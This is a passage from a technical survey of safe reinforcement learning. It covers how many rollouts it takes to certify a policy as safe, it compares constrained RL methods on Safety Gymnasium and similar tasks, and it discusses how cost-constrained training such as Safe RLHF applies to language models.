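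These advantages are decisive when training takes place in a simulator and only the final policy has to be safe. Spoor and colleagues ask whether the goal should be to reduce violations during training or simply to deploy the best policy that training produced. If the goal is to deploy the best policy, it helps to save many policies during training, because an oscillating run passes through safe ones repeatedly. But picking the policy with the best measured score favours those whose rollouts happened to go well, so the chosen policy needs to be tested on fresh rollouts before anyone relies on it.

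## How many rollouts does it take to call a policy safe?

SCPO's projection treats every measured value of g as exact. When the policy or its environment is random, a batch of rollouts only estimates g, so an unsafe policy can pass a test by luck. Making this unlikely can take anywhere from dozens to many millions of rollouts, depending on what they measure and how training produced the policy.

### Counting failures

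Suppose each rollout fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in N rollouts is then (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 1% or more, this chance is at most 0.99ᴺ, which first drops below 5% at N = 299. So after 299 rollouts with no failures, we can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that a policy with a failure rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing all 299 rollouts. For another small threshold q, the number of rollouts needed without a failure is roughly 3/q.

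A training run tests many policies, and each test is another chance to pass an unsafe one. For the claim to hold jointly over 1,000 updates with 95% confidence, each test's error probability can be at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. RL-SGF's safety theorem divides its failure probability in the same way. Each update then needs 986 clean rollouts, only about three times as many as a single test would, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. The total is still 986,000 rollouts, or 114 days of continuous running at ten seconds each. Rejected candidates also count toward the number of tests.

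Requiring zero failures rejects many good policies. A policy with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed 1%, has only a 37% chance of completing 986 rollouts without a failure. A tester can allow some failures by running more rollouts. One failure in 473 rollouts, or two in 628, also supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1% at 95% confidence, provided that the tester fixes the sample size in advance. The general formula is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing no more failures than the tester observed is exactly 5%.

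GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) apply this bound in *CORE-RL* to finished policies that a customer can run but not inspect. They trained twelve policies, one for each combination of four algorithms and three Safety Gymnasium tasks, and ran each for 10,000 episodes. An episode counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete its task or if the total cost exceeded 100, so a policy couldn't look safe by ending its episodes early. With a failure limit of 5%, only two of the twelve passed. One policy failed in 4.6% of its episodes but didn't pass, because the upper bound on its failure rate was still 5.1% after 10,000 rollouts.

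### Measuring an average cost

An expected cost takes more rollouts to pin down, because a rollout's score can be any number in a wide range. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If the total cost of each rollout lies in a range of width R, the average over N independent rollouts misses the true mean by more than ε with a probability of at most

2 exp(−2Nε²/R²).

Suppose each step costs between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The discounted total then lies within ±(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁹⁹) ≈ ±86.6, a range of width R ≈ 173.2. Estimating the expected total to within 1 at 95% confidence takes R² ln(40)/2, or about 55,000 episodes. If costs can't be negative, R halves and the number of episodes falls to about 14,000.

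*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Mestres and colleagues, omits the leading factor of 2 from the inequality, which would give about 45,000 episodes. That number is correct if the tester is concerned only with underestimating the cost, but the paper's statement covers errors in both directions.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution in the range, including one in which half the rollouts have a cost of +86.6 and half have a cost of −86.6. Real costs usually vary much less. If their standard deviation were 5, about 96 rollouts would be enough by the usual normal approximation. The inequality also requires more data than necessary when failures are rare. For pass/fail scores, it requires about 15,000 rollouts without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%, while the exact calculation requires 299. In an extreme case from *CORE-RL*, a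 policy had a mean reward of 26.45 over 10,000 episodes, but Hoeffding's inequality guaranteed only −273.5. This gap corresponds to an assumed range of about 20,000.

Many researchers use Student's t-test, which replaces the range with the measured standard deviation. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses it to compute an upper bound on a policy's expected costs before releasing the policy. The bootstrap, a common alternative, resamples the recorded rollouts many times to estimate how much their average varies. Both methods usually need far fewer rollouts, but neither gives a strict guarantee for small samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the t-test is exact only if the sum of the scores is normally distributed.

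When disasters are rare, costs are far from normally distributed. Suppose a policy causes a cost of 100 once in a thousand rollouts and no cost otherwise. A sample of 100 rollouts contains no disaster 90% of the time. The sample mean and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t-test gives an upper bound of zero, although the true expected cost is 0.1. The bootstrap gives the same bound because it only resamples the observed costs.

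Newer "betting-based" bounds are a better compromise, because they adapt to the measured spread but remain valid for any bounded score and any sample size. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) uses one to evaluate robot policies.

### From expected cost to single runs

A tight enough limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the chance of any violation in a run, but discounting weakens this link because later violations count for less. Let the cost be 1 at every unsafe step and 0 otherwise. If a run becomes unsafe at any step up to step T, its discounted count of unsafe steps is at least γᵀ, because earlier steps have larger weights. Averaging over runs gives

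E[discounted count] ≥ γᵀ · P(any violation up to step T).

If the expected count is at most γᵀδ, the chance of a violation is therefore at most δ.

Mestres and colleagues use this result in a remark in their RSGF-RL paper, but the sign of one term appears to be wrong. Their constraint requires the expected discounted sum of a cost R(s) to be at most zero. They set R(s) to 1 in unsafe states and 0 in safe ones, and add γᵀδ/Σγᵗ in both cases. This cost is always positive, so no policy could satisfy the constraint. The theorems they cite appear to be those in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, which require the discounted sum of the probabilities of being safe to be at least Σγᵗ − γᵀδ. Equivalently, the expected discounted number of unsafe steps must be at most γᵀδ. The extra term should therefore be subtracted. Each step would then have a small allowance, and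 the allowances would add up to γᵀδ, except that the sums in the remark and the constraint differ by one step.

Such a limit can be very strict. With γ = 0.99, T = 200 and δ = 5%, the expected discounted count may be at most 0.0067. Without discounting, the limit is δ itself, but a policy that stays unsafe for many steps can exceed it even if it is rarely unsafe. If 0.1% of runs were unsafe for all 200 steps, the expected count would be 0.2, four times the limit. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* therefore guarantees a solution to the tightened problem only if some policy has a violation probability of at most δ divided by the number of steps, which is 0.025% here.

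The expected count is also a poor test metric. Even if a tester never sees an unsafe step, using Hoeffding's inequality to show that the expected discounted count is below 0.0067 takes about 250 million rollouts at 95% confidence. Showing directly that fewer than 5% of runs contain a violation takes only 59 violation-free rollouts at the same confidence. The cost formulation is useful during training, but a final test should count the runs with violations.

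### Choosing and testing on the same rollouts

All these calculations assume that the policy doesn't depend on the rollouts that test it. Picking the best of several policies breaks this assumption. Suppose training produces twenty candidates that each fail in 2% of rollouts, and each gets 100 test rollouts. Each candidate has a 13% chance of no failures, so there is a 94% chance that at least one has none. A candidate picked because it had no failures is no safer than the others. SCPO's fixed scenario set has a similar weakness. Training accepts only policies that pass on it, so passing is weak evidence of safety in other scenarios.

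One solution is a set of bounds that hold for all candidates at once. With twenty candidates, showing a failure rate below 1% this way takes 597 clean rollouts each, or 11,940 in total. Choosing a winner first and testing only that policy on new rollouts usually takes fewer. For example, 100 rollouts per candidate and 299 for the final test add up to 2,299. Because the final test uses new rollouts, it is unbiased even if the earlier ones led to a poor choice. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) takes this approach, fixing its candidate policy before drawing the validation rollouts.

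High-confidence policy improvement makes this separation part of the algorithm. It splits the data in two and uses the first part to find a promising new policy. It then uses the second part to compute a confidence bound on that policy's performance or safety. If the bound is good enough, the algorithm returns the new policy, and otherwise it keeps the old one. The search can also use the first part to predict which policies will pass this test. A wrong prediction wastes a test but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

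Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extend the idea to machine learning in general. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the random data and a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns for that data. The ordinary constraint g(θ) ≤ 0 applies to one policy, whereas this one applies to the algorithm that chooses the policy. The algorithm's designer has to make sure that this constraint holds. The user only has to define the undesirable behaviour and choose δ, and doesn't need to know the value of g for any policy.

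Thomas and colleagues tested such an algorithm on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and g measured whether a new policy made dangerously low blood sugar more common than under the initial treatment. The data came only from the initial treatment, so no patient tried a new policy before the algorithm approved it. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. By the zero-failure formula, 200 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that its failure rate in this simulation is below 1.5%.

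The guarantee is only as reliable as the bound used in the test. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm safe only if its guarantee holds regardless of how its settings are tuned, and calls versions that use the t-test or the bootstrap "semi-safe". *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a slightly weaker test. It adopts a new driving policy when the bootstrap lower bound on that policy's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance on the same test data, without accounting for the error in that estimate.

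Careful tests often reject real improvements. In *CSPI-MT*, Kallus (2024) argues that existing safety checks fall back on the old policy too often because they have little statistical power. He tests several candidates while controlling the overall error rate, which makes a good one more likely to pass. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also uses bounds that hold for all its candidates at once, and keeps the existing policy unless one of them shows an improvement.

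### Repeated looks and dependent rollouts

Testing a single policy repeatedly creates the same bias. Suppose a tester wants 299 clean rollouts in a row and restarts the count after every failure. Any policy that sometimes succeeds will eventually pass. A policy that fails 1% of the time will pass after about 1,900 rollouts on average, and one that fails 2% of the time after about 21,000.

Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the data by making each look stricter, so the total chance of error stays below a set level. They can stop early when the evidence is clear, which saves rollouts. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops a sequential test that compares robot policies on graded scores as well as pass/fail results, and *AnyRank* (2026) uses sequential testing to rank policies.

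The rollouts also have to be independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, lets each job start from the state that earlier jobs left, so one mistake can affect every later job. Suppose a robot does ten jobs in each of thirty runs without a failure. Treating all 300 jobs as independent would put the failure rate below 1%. If a fault in a run always affected all ten jobs, there would be only thirty independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%.

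A policy that has to work in new places must also be tested in a varied sample of places. Three hundred violation-free rollouts in three buildings give little evidence about a fourth. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for this by treating both the tasks and the rollouts on each task as random samples.

### Using evidence from an older policy

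Testing a new policy directly means running it before anyone knows whether it is safe. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) avoids this by using rollouts of a safe base policy to bound the failure probability of a new policy that is close to it.

The method first bounds the base policy's failure probability by ε_base. It then requires

π_new(a | s) ≤ α · π_base(a | s)

for every state and action. If the base policy swerves left with probability 1% in some state, a new policy with α = 1.12 may do so with a probability of at most 1.12%. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so over T steps no trajectory can become more than αᵀ times as likely. This includes the trajectories that end in failure, so the new policy's failure probability is at most ε_base · αᵀ.

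SPoRt enforces the ratio limit by projecting the new policy's action distribution at every step onto the nearest distribution that satisfies the limit. Like a safety filter, this projection has to run whenever the policy does, but it needs no model of the environment. For Gaussian policies, it is a small convex problem that a desktop computer solves in milliseconds. Cloete and colleagues also modify PPO to use the projected policy in the environment during training, so the bound also applies to the policies run during training.

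The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit and avoid a hazard. About 10,000 rollouts of the base policy gave a bound of ε_base = 0.9%, with a one-in-ten-million chance that the bound was wrong. With runs of at most 21 steps, α = 1.12 raised the bound to about 10% and shortened the average successful run by 2.1%. At α = 1.25, the bound reached 100%, which made it useless.

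The new policies were much safer than the bound suggested. Based on 1,000 test rollouts for each setting, the failure rate was below about 2.5% over this range of α. With the modified PPO, it was still below that level at α = 100, where successful runs were 14% shorter. Most of the improvement therefore came at settings where the theory gives no guarantee in advance.

The factor αᵀ makes long runs especially difficult. Keeping the bound at 10% over 200 steps would require α ≈ 1.012, which allows almost no change to the policy. To keep T small, Cloete and colleagues made the robot choose actions a tenth as often. The method also needs a stochastic base policy, because the ratio is infinite for any action the base policy never takes. This rules out the deterministic controllers in SCPO's experiments.

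One could also use SPoRt in stages, by testing each new policy on its own rollouts and making it the next base policy. This would replace the accumulated factor αᵀ with a fresh measurement, but each stage would require thousands more rollouts.

### Very rare failures

A run of 299 failure-free rollouts is weak evidence that a policy is safe if one failure in a thousand would be unacceptable. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million failure-free rollouts, and any change to the policy means starting again. More efficient statistics can't reduce this number much, because it follows directly from the probability of seeing no failures.

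Importance sampling can reduce the number of rollouts needed by making dangerous situations more common in a simulator. If the car ahead brakes suddenly 100 times as often in the tests as on the road, each resulting crash counts one hundredth as much. Badithela and colleagues mention that researchers have used this approach to evaluate self-driving policies. It requires knowing how common each situation is in reality, and it works poorly if the failures come from situations that nobody thought to make more frequent.

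### From the simulator to the real machine

A simulator can supply millions of rollouts, but the statistics then apply to the simulator. GS and colleagues showed how much small differences can matter by adding noise to a robot's sensors and actions in a navigation task. Their best policy failed in 2.9% of normal episodes. Adding Gaussian noise to its actions at their 10% setting hardly changed that rate, but adding the same level of noise to its sensor readings as well raised it to 68%.

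SPoRt's theorem also covers a change of environment. If every transition is at most 1% more likely in reality than in the simulator, the failure probability over 200 steps could be up to 1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3 times as high. With a 5% limit, the factor is over 17,000. These are worst cases, but establishing even a 1% limit for a real robot would be very hard.

Badithela and colleagues measure the gap between simulation and reality instead of assuming a limit on it. They note that most robotics studies report success rates from 20 to 40 real trials. With no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 14% after 20 trials and 7% after 40. Their method, SureSim, runs a few trials both on the real robot and in a matching simulation, and many more in simulation only. It estimates real performance by adding the average real-minus-simulated difference in the paired trials to the simulated average.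 If the robot averages 0.90 in simulation and scores 0.05 lower in reality on the paired trials, the estimate is 0.85. The confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in both numbers.

In pick-and-place tests with a robot arm, using 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16. On average, SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than testing without simulation to reach the same precision.

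The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual real trials. For the 60 paired trials above, the correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.72. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 20%. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations didn't help.

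SureSim estimates average performance, but rare failures are harder to estimate. If no failures occur in 60 paired real and simulated trials, the real failure rate could still be almost 5 percentage points higher than the simulated one. Further simulations can't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the small number of real trials.

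## What do direct comparisons show?

Choosing between training methods requires running them on the same task. Most such comparisons now use Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks released in 2023. In its navigation tasks, a simple robot called Point or Car drives to goals or presses buttons and incurs a cost for entering hazardous areas. In its locomotion tasks, a simulated body such as a humanoid earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for moving too fast. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. If each unsafe step costs 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a robot can spend an average of 2.5% of its time in hazards and still count as safe.

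### Twelve methods on nine tasks

*CSPO* reports one of the broadest recent comparisons. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon trained their own method and eleven others on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks. They ran each method with five seeds, a cost limit of 25 and 10 million steps per run, divided into 500 epochs. The table shows the return, with the cost in brackets, for six of the methods on four tasks. Both numbers are averages over the last 100 epochs, excluding the most extreme values.

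| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Hopper | PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 3,232 (24.5) | 6,497 (18.0) | 1,692 (7.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,134 (24.3) | 6,415 (25.5) | 607 (22.6) | 21.8 (22.0) |
| PID control | 3,190 (25.3) | 6,417 (26.4) | 1,579 (21.4) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| CPO | 3,056 (19.6) | 6,213 (18.3) | 1,639 (28.1) | 22.6 (26.9) |
| PCPO | 1,729 (18.5) | 4,706 (14.7) | 1,113 (22.5) | 19.8 (27.1) |
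| C-TRPO | 3,043 (18.0) | 5,451 (15.9) | 1,597 (23.2) | 19.3 (24.8) |

CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, and on the four navigation tasks it had the highest return of any method that did so. On the half-cheetah, however, its return of 2,008 was lower than those of three other methods that stayed within the limit: C-TRPO (2,749), PID control (2,798) and FOCOPS (2,871), another method based on Lagrange multipliers.

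Many of CSPO's leads are small. On Ant, Humanoid and PointButton, its 95% confidence interval overlaps PPO-Lagrangian's. Counting only passes and failures also exaggerates some differences. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four of the nine tasks, but on three of those its cost was between 25.5 and 26.8. With a limit of 27, it would have failed only on Swimmer, where its cost was 30.5.

The trust-region methods did worse on the navigation tasks. CPO exceeded the limit on three of the four, and so did C-TRPO, even though its trust region is meant to contain only safe policies. On CarButton, both ended with a cost above 33.

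The results for PCPO contradict those that Yang and colleagues reported when they introduced it in 2020. On their tasks, PCPO got about 15% more reward than earlier methods, including CPO, with less than a third of the constraint violation. In the table, PCPO has a lower return than CPO on all four tasks, and little more than half of CPO's return on Ant. It also has lower costs on the three locomotion tasks, which may explain some of the difference in return. But CPO was already within the limit on Ant and Humanoid, so PCPO didn't need lower costs there. The two papers used different tasks and settings, so it's unclear whether PCPO was a poor fit for the newer tasks or just poorly tuned.

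Tuning may also explain the results for PID control. Its returns on Ant and Humanoid were about the same as PPO-Lagrangian's, but on PointGoal it scored 6.4, against 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. A gap that large suggests that its settings suited running but not navigation. CSPO had an advantage here, because Belouadah and colleagues chose its main parameter, α, separately for locomotion (0.85) and navigation (0.3) but list a single configuration for each baseline. They also tried a version that sets α automatically, which controlled cost about as well as the tuned values but didn't consistently improve on them.

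### What final costs leave out

For six of the twelve methods, *CSPO* also reports the number of unsafe epochs, in which the average cost exceeded the limit. These counts can rank methods differently from the final costs. On CarButton, PID control had the fewest unsafe epochs of the six (108) but a final cost of 32.7, while PPO-Lagrangian had 214 unsafe epochs and a final cost of 25.8. On Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian each had about 122 unsafe epochs, although both had final costs below 25.

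CSPO had the fewest unsafe epochs on five of the nine tasks. It trailed by the most on Humanoid, where it had 101 and a method called CUP had 36.

The counts don't measure how far an epoch's average cost exceeds the limit, so 25.1 counts the same as 100. Each epoch's average also covers only about 20 navigation episodes, so a policy whose true cost is exactly 25 would exceed the limit in roughly half of its epochs by chance. Cautious methods therefore score better on this measure than methods that aim for the limit. But the six methods don't include CPO, PCPO or C-TRPO, which ended well below the limit on Ant and Humanoid.

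The counts may also leave out early training. The paper defines violation frequency only over the period after the first 30% of training, which excludes the time when a Lagrangian method has to break the limit before its multiplier can grow. PPO-Lagrangian's 214 unsafe epochs on CarButton are 61% of the epochs counted if the counts use the same window, and 43% if they cover the whole run.

All of these results come from the developers of one of the competing methods. Researchers who weren't promoting a new training algorithm have produced some evidence, but on narrower questions. Spoor and colleagues compared only ways of setting the multiplier, and GS and colleagues tested only finished policies.

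### Projecting actions with a learned filter

Chzhen and Donti (2026), in *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections*, compared Lagrangian methods with a projection of actions instead of parameters. An encoder network maps the state and the proposed action to a point in a small abstract space. Training arranges this space so that safe actions fall inside a ball and unsafe ones outside it. The projection moves any outside point into the ball, and a decoder network turns that point back into an action. This is much faster than solving an optimization problem at every step, but it doesn't guarantee that the new action is safe.

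The experiments combined the filter with PPO on two harder navigation tasks, using 50 seeds. The baselines included TRPO (the unconstrained trust-region method that CPO extends) and a Lagrangian version of TRPO.

| Method | PointGoal2 reward | PointGoal2 cost | PointPush2 reward | PointPush2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with learned projection | −1.12 | 24.3 | −0.07 | 7.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.24 | 54.1 | 0.60 | 31.3 |
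| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.37 | 89.0 | −0.77 | 28.2 |
| PPO, no constraint | 13.26 | 167.5 | 0.41 | 59.9 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 15.58 | 164.1 | 0.20 | 106.9 |

The learned projection had the lowest cost on both tasks. Its reward was lower than PPO-Lagrangian's on both, but higher than TRPO-Lagrangian's on PointPush2. These rewards mostly measure progress towards the goal, so a robot that never moved would score about zero and rarely incur a cost. The policies with the learned projection did slightly worse than such a robot. The two Lagrangian methods made some progress on PointGoal2, but at a cost well above the usual limit of 25.

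The average cost of 7.7 on PointPush2 also had a large standard deviation, 37.5. Costs of 190 in two of fifty episodes and zero in the rest would give almost the same mean and standard deviation. It is unclear whether the 50 seeds were separate training runs or separate tests of a trained policy. If they were tests, the standard deviation doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

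The filter had to learn from unsafe actions before PPO training began. Chzhen and Donti collected 100,000 state-action pairs with a random policy, and about half were unsafe. The finished PPO-Lagrangian policy would take roughly 900 episodes of PointGoal2 to cause that many violations. The cost columns don't include the violations from collecting the filter's training data.

### RSGF-RL against CPO

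Mestres and colleagues compared RSGF-RL with CPO and with an earlier version of RSGF-RL that uses only episodes from the current policy. In the navigation task, a robot crosses a simplified floor plan to reach a target. Each method ran for 1,500 iterations of 100 episodes, with five seeds. Both versions of RSGF-RL outperformed CPO. They also stayed safe throughout training, or recovered when they started from an unsafe policy.

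In the cart-pole task, the policy has to balance a pole on a moving cart without hitting a wall. Each method had 300 iterations of 30 episodes. All of them, including CPO, kept the safety metric below zero throughout, so they differed only in performance. RSGF-RL again did better than CPO, and in both tasks the variant with clipped importance weights did best. On cart-pole, that variant made two updates per iteration, each using half of the episodes, so it used the same number of rollouts as the other methods.

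In these experiments, a policy counts as "safe" if its discounted constraint total, averaged over episodes, is at most zero. In the navigation task, a step inside an obstacle adds 0.99 to the total, and a step in the open subtracts up to 0.01. (This treats distance from an obstacle as negative in open space, as the cart-pole version does.) Steps in the open can subtract at most 0.32 over an episode, while a collision step halfway through adds about 0.60 after discounting. A policy could therefore spend a step inside an obstacle in up to half of its episodes and still satisfy the constraint.

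The safety theorem doesn't explain why training stayed safe either, because it requires far more data than the experiment used. Even if the estimate of g could be off by as much as 1, about three times the largest possible safety margin, the theorem would require about 7,500 episodes per update just to estimate g with an error probability of 5%. The experiment used 100. The result shows that RSGF-RL can stay safe with much less data than the theorem requires, at least on this task.

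CPO's trust-region limit was 0.15 in the navigation task, 0.0004 on cart-pole, and 0.01 in *CSPO*. Suitable values depend on the task, but differences this large mean that "CPO" isn't the same baseline in each comparison.

### LB-SGD against Bayesian optimisation and Lagrangian training

In the small test problems described earlier, LB-SGD was much faster than LineBO and SafeOpt, and on the four-parameter quadratic it also needed fewer measurements. The theory suggests the opposite ranking for measurements. Usmanova and colleagues list a bound of order γ/ε² for SafeOpt, where γ depends on the kernel and the number of parameters, and d²/ε⁷ for LB-SGD. With four parameters and a tolerance of 0.1, these are 100γ and 160 million, ignoring constants, so SafeOpt has the smaller bound unless γ exceeds 1.6 million.

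The bounds describe worst cases and different goals, since SafeOpt searches for the best policy it can safely reach and LB-SGD only for a point where no small change helps. The test's very low noise also favoured LB-SGD. LineBO has a proof of safety under constraints but not of convergence, so even a theoretical comparison is missing.

In the Safety Gym experiment, LB-SGD met the cost limit with slightly lower task performance than a Lagrangian method, but training started from policies already trained on an easier task. Only LB-SGD needs such a start, so the comparison doesn't show the Lagrangian method's main advantage. A full comparison would also count the rollouts and violations from that earlier training.

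### Why the numbers can't be pooled

These results can't be combined into an overall ranking, even for methods that appear in several papers. PPO-Lagrangian scored 21.8 on PointGoal in one paper and 2.24 on PointGoal2 in another. PointGoal2 is harder, but the training settings may also have differed.

The methods also differ in their starting policies. RSGF-RL, LB-SGD and SCPO are designed to start from a safe policy, while PPO-Lagrangian usually starts from a random network. This difference may hardly matter in the locomotion tasks, because an untrained robot is usually too slow to break the speed limit. In navigation tasks, however, an untrained robot can wander into hazards from the first episode.

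The amount of data also varies. The runs in *CSPO* correspond to about 10,000 full-length episodes, compared with 150,000 shorter ones in the RSGF-RL navigation task and 9,000 on cart-pole. Some methods use additional rollouts for safety, such as those for the filter's training data, LB-SGD's first training phase or SCPO's rejected candidates. A comparison that counts only policy updates leaves these rollouts out.

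### The missing comparison for SCPO

The SCPO paper does not compare SCPO with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, RSGF-RL, LB-SGD or plain backtracking. The cart-pole with a wall would be a good first test for such a comparison, because a standard linear controller can balance the pole and serve as the backup controller. But the reward would have to change. The policy currently earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, so a good backup controller already gets nearly the maximum. Rewarding the policy for holding the cart close to the wall would make the safety constraint matter.

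Every method would start from the same backup controller plus a neural network that initially outputs zero. An episode would fail if the pole fell or the cart hit the wall within 200 steps, and g would be the failure probability minus 5%. Random pushes on the cart would make measurements of g noisy. This metric suits all the methods because it can be measured directly and also has a likelihood-ratio gradient if the policy is stochastic. All policies would therefore add the same small Gaussian noise to their actions. LB-SGD could run both with this gradient and with only measured values, since Usmanova and colleagues analyse both settings.

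Each method would get 9,000 episodes, as in the existing cart-pole experiment, including those used for probes, raw updates and rejected candidates. That makes 300 batches of 30 episodes, enough for 300 updates with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian or RSGF-RL. SCPO could make at most 150 updates because it has to measure both the raw update and the projected candidate. Backtracking could make 300 if its first attempt always passed, and fewer otherwise.

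Noisy evaluations would properly test SCPO's acceptance check. With a 5% limit, a batch of 30 rollouts passes if it contains at most one failure. A policy that fails 10% of the time would pass 18% of such checks, and SCPO gives unsafe policies more chances to pass because it keeps proposing candidates until one is accepted. SCPO and backtracking would both need a confidence margin or larger batches, which would leave them fewer updates. The comparison should let each method choose its own batch size within the budget.

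The researchers would save every policy that any method ran, including the trials. After training, they would test each one on 1,000 fresh episodes outside the budget to find out which were unsafe. That is enough episodes to measure a 5% failure rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. They could then report the final reward, the number of unsafe accepted policies, the number of unsafe trials and the total number of failed episodes during training. Readers could see, for instance, whether SCPO avoids unsafe final policies but runs many unsafe trials during training.

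Every method should also get the same number of tuning runs, on a variant of the task such as a cart with a longer pole. For PPO-Lagrangian, tuning should include the starting multiplier, because if it started at zero, the policy would have to leave the safe region before being penalized. Five seeds would be too few to show how often a method ends with an unsafe policy. If all of 59 runs ended safely, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs end unsafely, and cart-pole simulations take little enough compute to make 59 runs practical.

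The comparison with backtracking matters most because both methods would use the same raw updates and acceptance check. Any difference in results would therefore come from SCPO's bank of past updates and its QCQP.

CPO and RSGF-RL would probably do better than SCPO in this noisy version, because they get a gradient from every batch and don't use episodes on raw updates. SCPO would have its best chance in a second version without action noise or random pushes, where g is the worst result over a fixed set of starting positions. The likelihood-ratio formula doesn't work in that version, so only SCPO, backtracking and the measured-value version of LB-SGD would still be usable.

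## Does this carry over to language models?

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. A rollout is one sampled answer or, for an agent, a whole run in which the model calls tools and reads the results. The safety metric is usually a rate minus a limit. For example, g(θ) could be the share of harmful answers to a set of prompts, minus 5%. A classifier, a second language model, or a person decides which answers are harmful.

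Language models sample their tokens at random, and anyone with the weights can compute the probability of each token. The likelihood-ratio formula therefore gives a gradient for the harm rate, even if the judge is a black box. The formula also works for agents, because it doesn't need the probabilities of the tool results. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains tool-using agents on automated scores of whole runs and applies the gradient only to text the model wrote. However, it treats safety as part of the reward and sets no limit on violations.

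The strictest limit would require every possible answer to be safe. Ordinary sampling gives every answer a nonzero probability, so a model can't meet this limit if any harmful answer exists. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) calls the strict problem hard to solve with neural networks and describes the usual relaxation, which limits the expected cost instead.

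### A learned cost and a multiplier

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to score well on it. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model on judgements of which answer is more helpful and a separate cost model on judgements of which is more harmful. It then alternates between updating the language model and updating a Lagrange multiplier, using a moving average of the cost model's scores to estimate the expected cost.

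Comparisons alone can't determine where the limit should be, because they depend only on the difference between two costs. If C is the cost model's score, the standard loss models the probability that people find answer A more harmful than answer B as 1/(1 + e^(−(C(A) − C(B)))). Costs of 2 and −1 give the same probability as costs of 5 and 2, about 95%, so a limit of zero has no fixed meaning. Safe RLHF therefore also uses labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how an extra loss term pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

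Even with a meaningful zero, this constraint still limits only the average cost, so very safe answers can offset a harmful one. RAD, a later method, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies high-confidence policy improvement to Safe RLHF. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains the model with a stricter cost limit than the real one, so that the model is likely to pass a final test of its expected cost on reserved prompts. If the model fails, HC-RLHF returns no model.

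The stricter training limit requires the average cost plus K standard deviations to stay below the real limit. K depends on the batch size and the number of reserved prompts. With a batch of 64, 4,000 reserved prompts and a permitted failure probability of 10%, K is about 0.69. The final test needs a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so nearly all of the training margin compensates for small batches.

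In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just within the permitted 10%, but they resampled the same data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. In a second experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe RLHF met the three loosest, with one run for each limit.

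HC-RLHF's guarantee covers the cost model's scores, but the method leaves out the extra loss term that gives a score of zero a meaning. Its test can show that the average score is below zero, but not that this corresponds to any particular level of harm. The test also uses the same cost model as training. Adding prompts reduces the sampling error but can't correct a mistake in the cost model.

### When the judge is wrong

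*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) measured how a judge's errors affect a constraint. The multiplier settles when the judged harm rate equals the limit ε, so if the judge overestimates the rate by b, the true rate is ε − b. If the judge underestimates it by 3 percentage points, a 10% limit allows a true rate of 13%.

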